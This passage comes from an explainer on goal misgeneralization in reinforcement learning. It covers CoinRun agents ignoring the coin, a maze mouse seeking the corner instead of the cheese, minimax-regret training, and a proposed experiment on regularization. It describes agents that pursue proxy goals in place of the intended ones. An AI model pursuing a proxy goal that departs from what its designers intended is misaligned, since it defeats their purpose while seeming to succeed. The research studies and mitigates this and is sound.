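They then trained further agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and raising the percentage reduced it further. They also calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would run into it by accident. Even the agents trained without randomly placed coins reached the coin somewhat more often than that, so they hadn't ignored it completely.

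Counterexamples have to be clear enough that following the proxy loses reward. In a maze game, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and then went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training. The mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, presumably because heading for the corner still brought it close to the cheese.

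One agent can also learn more than one proxy. The CoinRun network had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic's estimate was highest next to the wall at the end of the level, and the coin did not noticeably affect it. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. A training setting may therefore favor different goals in different parts of the network.

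### Changing the levels instead of the penalty

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) change which levels the agent trains on rather than the regularization. Suppose returns (total rewards, with later rewards counting for less) range from 0 to 1, and a mouse that is meant to reach the cheese always heads for the corner instead. It scores 1 when the cheese is in the corner and 0 otherwise. If 1% of training levels are counterexamples, with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse averages 0.99. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average could therefore produce this mouse. They prove that this can happen whenever the share of counterexample levels is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates.

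Their alternative uses regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the agent's own:

regret(level) = best return(level) − agent's return(level)

Training then minimizes the agent's regret while an adversary chooses levels to maximize it. Against the corner-seeking mouse, the adversary would choose only levels with the cheese outside the corner, and regret would rise from 0.01 to 1. If training gets within 0.02 of the optimum, the agent's average return is within 0.02 of the best possible for every mixture of the available levels. The method resembles group DRO, but nobody has to identify the proxy or label the groups in advance. Having the adversary maximize regret instead of minimizing return also keeps it from choosing levels that no agent could solve, since regret on these is zero.

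Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid-world games. Counterexamples made up 0.001% to 10% of the levels their generator produced. Agents trained in the ordinary way, on randomly drawn levels, learned the proxy until the share of counterexamples reached about 10% in two of the games and 1% in the third. In the game with cheese in the corner, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the intended goal at 1%. With the most advanced method, which also edited levels and used the exact best return for each, agents learned the intended goal in all three games at every share above zero.

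In practice the best possible return is usually unknown. The simpler methods estimated it from the highest return the agent had achieved on a level. This estimate failed in a game where the agent collects keys to open chests. Chests were scarce in the counterexample levels, so the agent rarely achieved a high return there by chance, and the estimated regret was too low. The method that edited levels then did worse than ordinary training.

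The approach also depends on the adversary finding counterexample levels. When the generator produced none, the approach worked only if the edits could create them. The reward has to be correct on these levels, and people can't provide a correct reward in the vault example. Within these limits, there is much more direct evidence that changing the training levels alters the learned goal than that a penalty does.

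### The missing experiment on regularization and goals

Two arXiv searches found no study that varies regularization strength and measures which goal an agent learns, although a wider search might find one. The closest work is by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, who compared learning-rate schedules instead of varying a penalty, and measured how widely bad behavior spread in a language model.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, developed measurements that would suit such a study. They trained 108 agents to reach an object with a particular color and shape in a maze, most of them in two stages with a different target in each. They then offered every agent 276 pairs of objects, 100 times each, and recorded which object it reached first. The preferences were fairly consistent, since a single score for each object predicted the more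 popular object in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores.

Shape generally influenced these preferences more than color, but the dominant feature can vary. In an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. After the second stage of training, agents still valued features of the first target. When both targets shared a feature, it kept agents from learning to value the new feature, much as in gradient starvation. A penalty applied only in the last stage might therefore have to overcome a goal the agent had already learned.

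Brown and Young used one network design, one learning rate and one random seed per agent, so their results can't show what regularization does. Reinforcement learning also has less theory than supervised learning for predicting its effects. *Optimization and Regularization Under Arbitrary Objectives* (2025) describes regularization's role in reinforcement learning as considerably less explicit, and notes that performance can depend heavily on the strength of an L2 penalty. Reinforcement learning often adds an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied. Changing the L2 penalty or the entropy bonus can change which situations the agent explores, and so which counterexamples it meets.

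A direct test would keep the levels and rewards fixed, vary the regularization strength λ, and measure the agent's preferences between pairs of objects that separate the intended goal from the proxy. It would need many random seeds at each λ, because changing the seed alone can switch an agent from preferring color to preferring shape. It should also compare agents that are equally good at reaching their training targets, because the effect of a penalty that only slowed learning could be mistaken for a change of goal.
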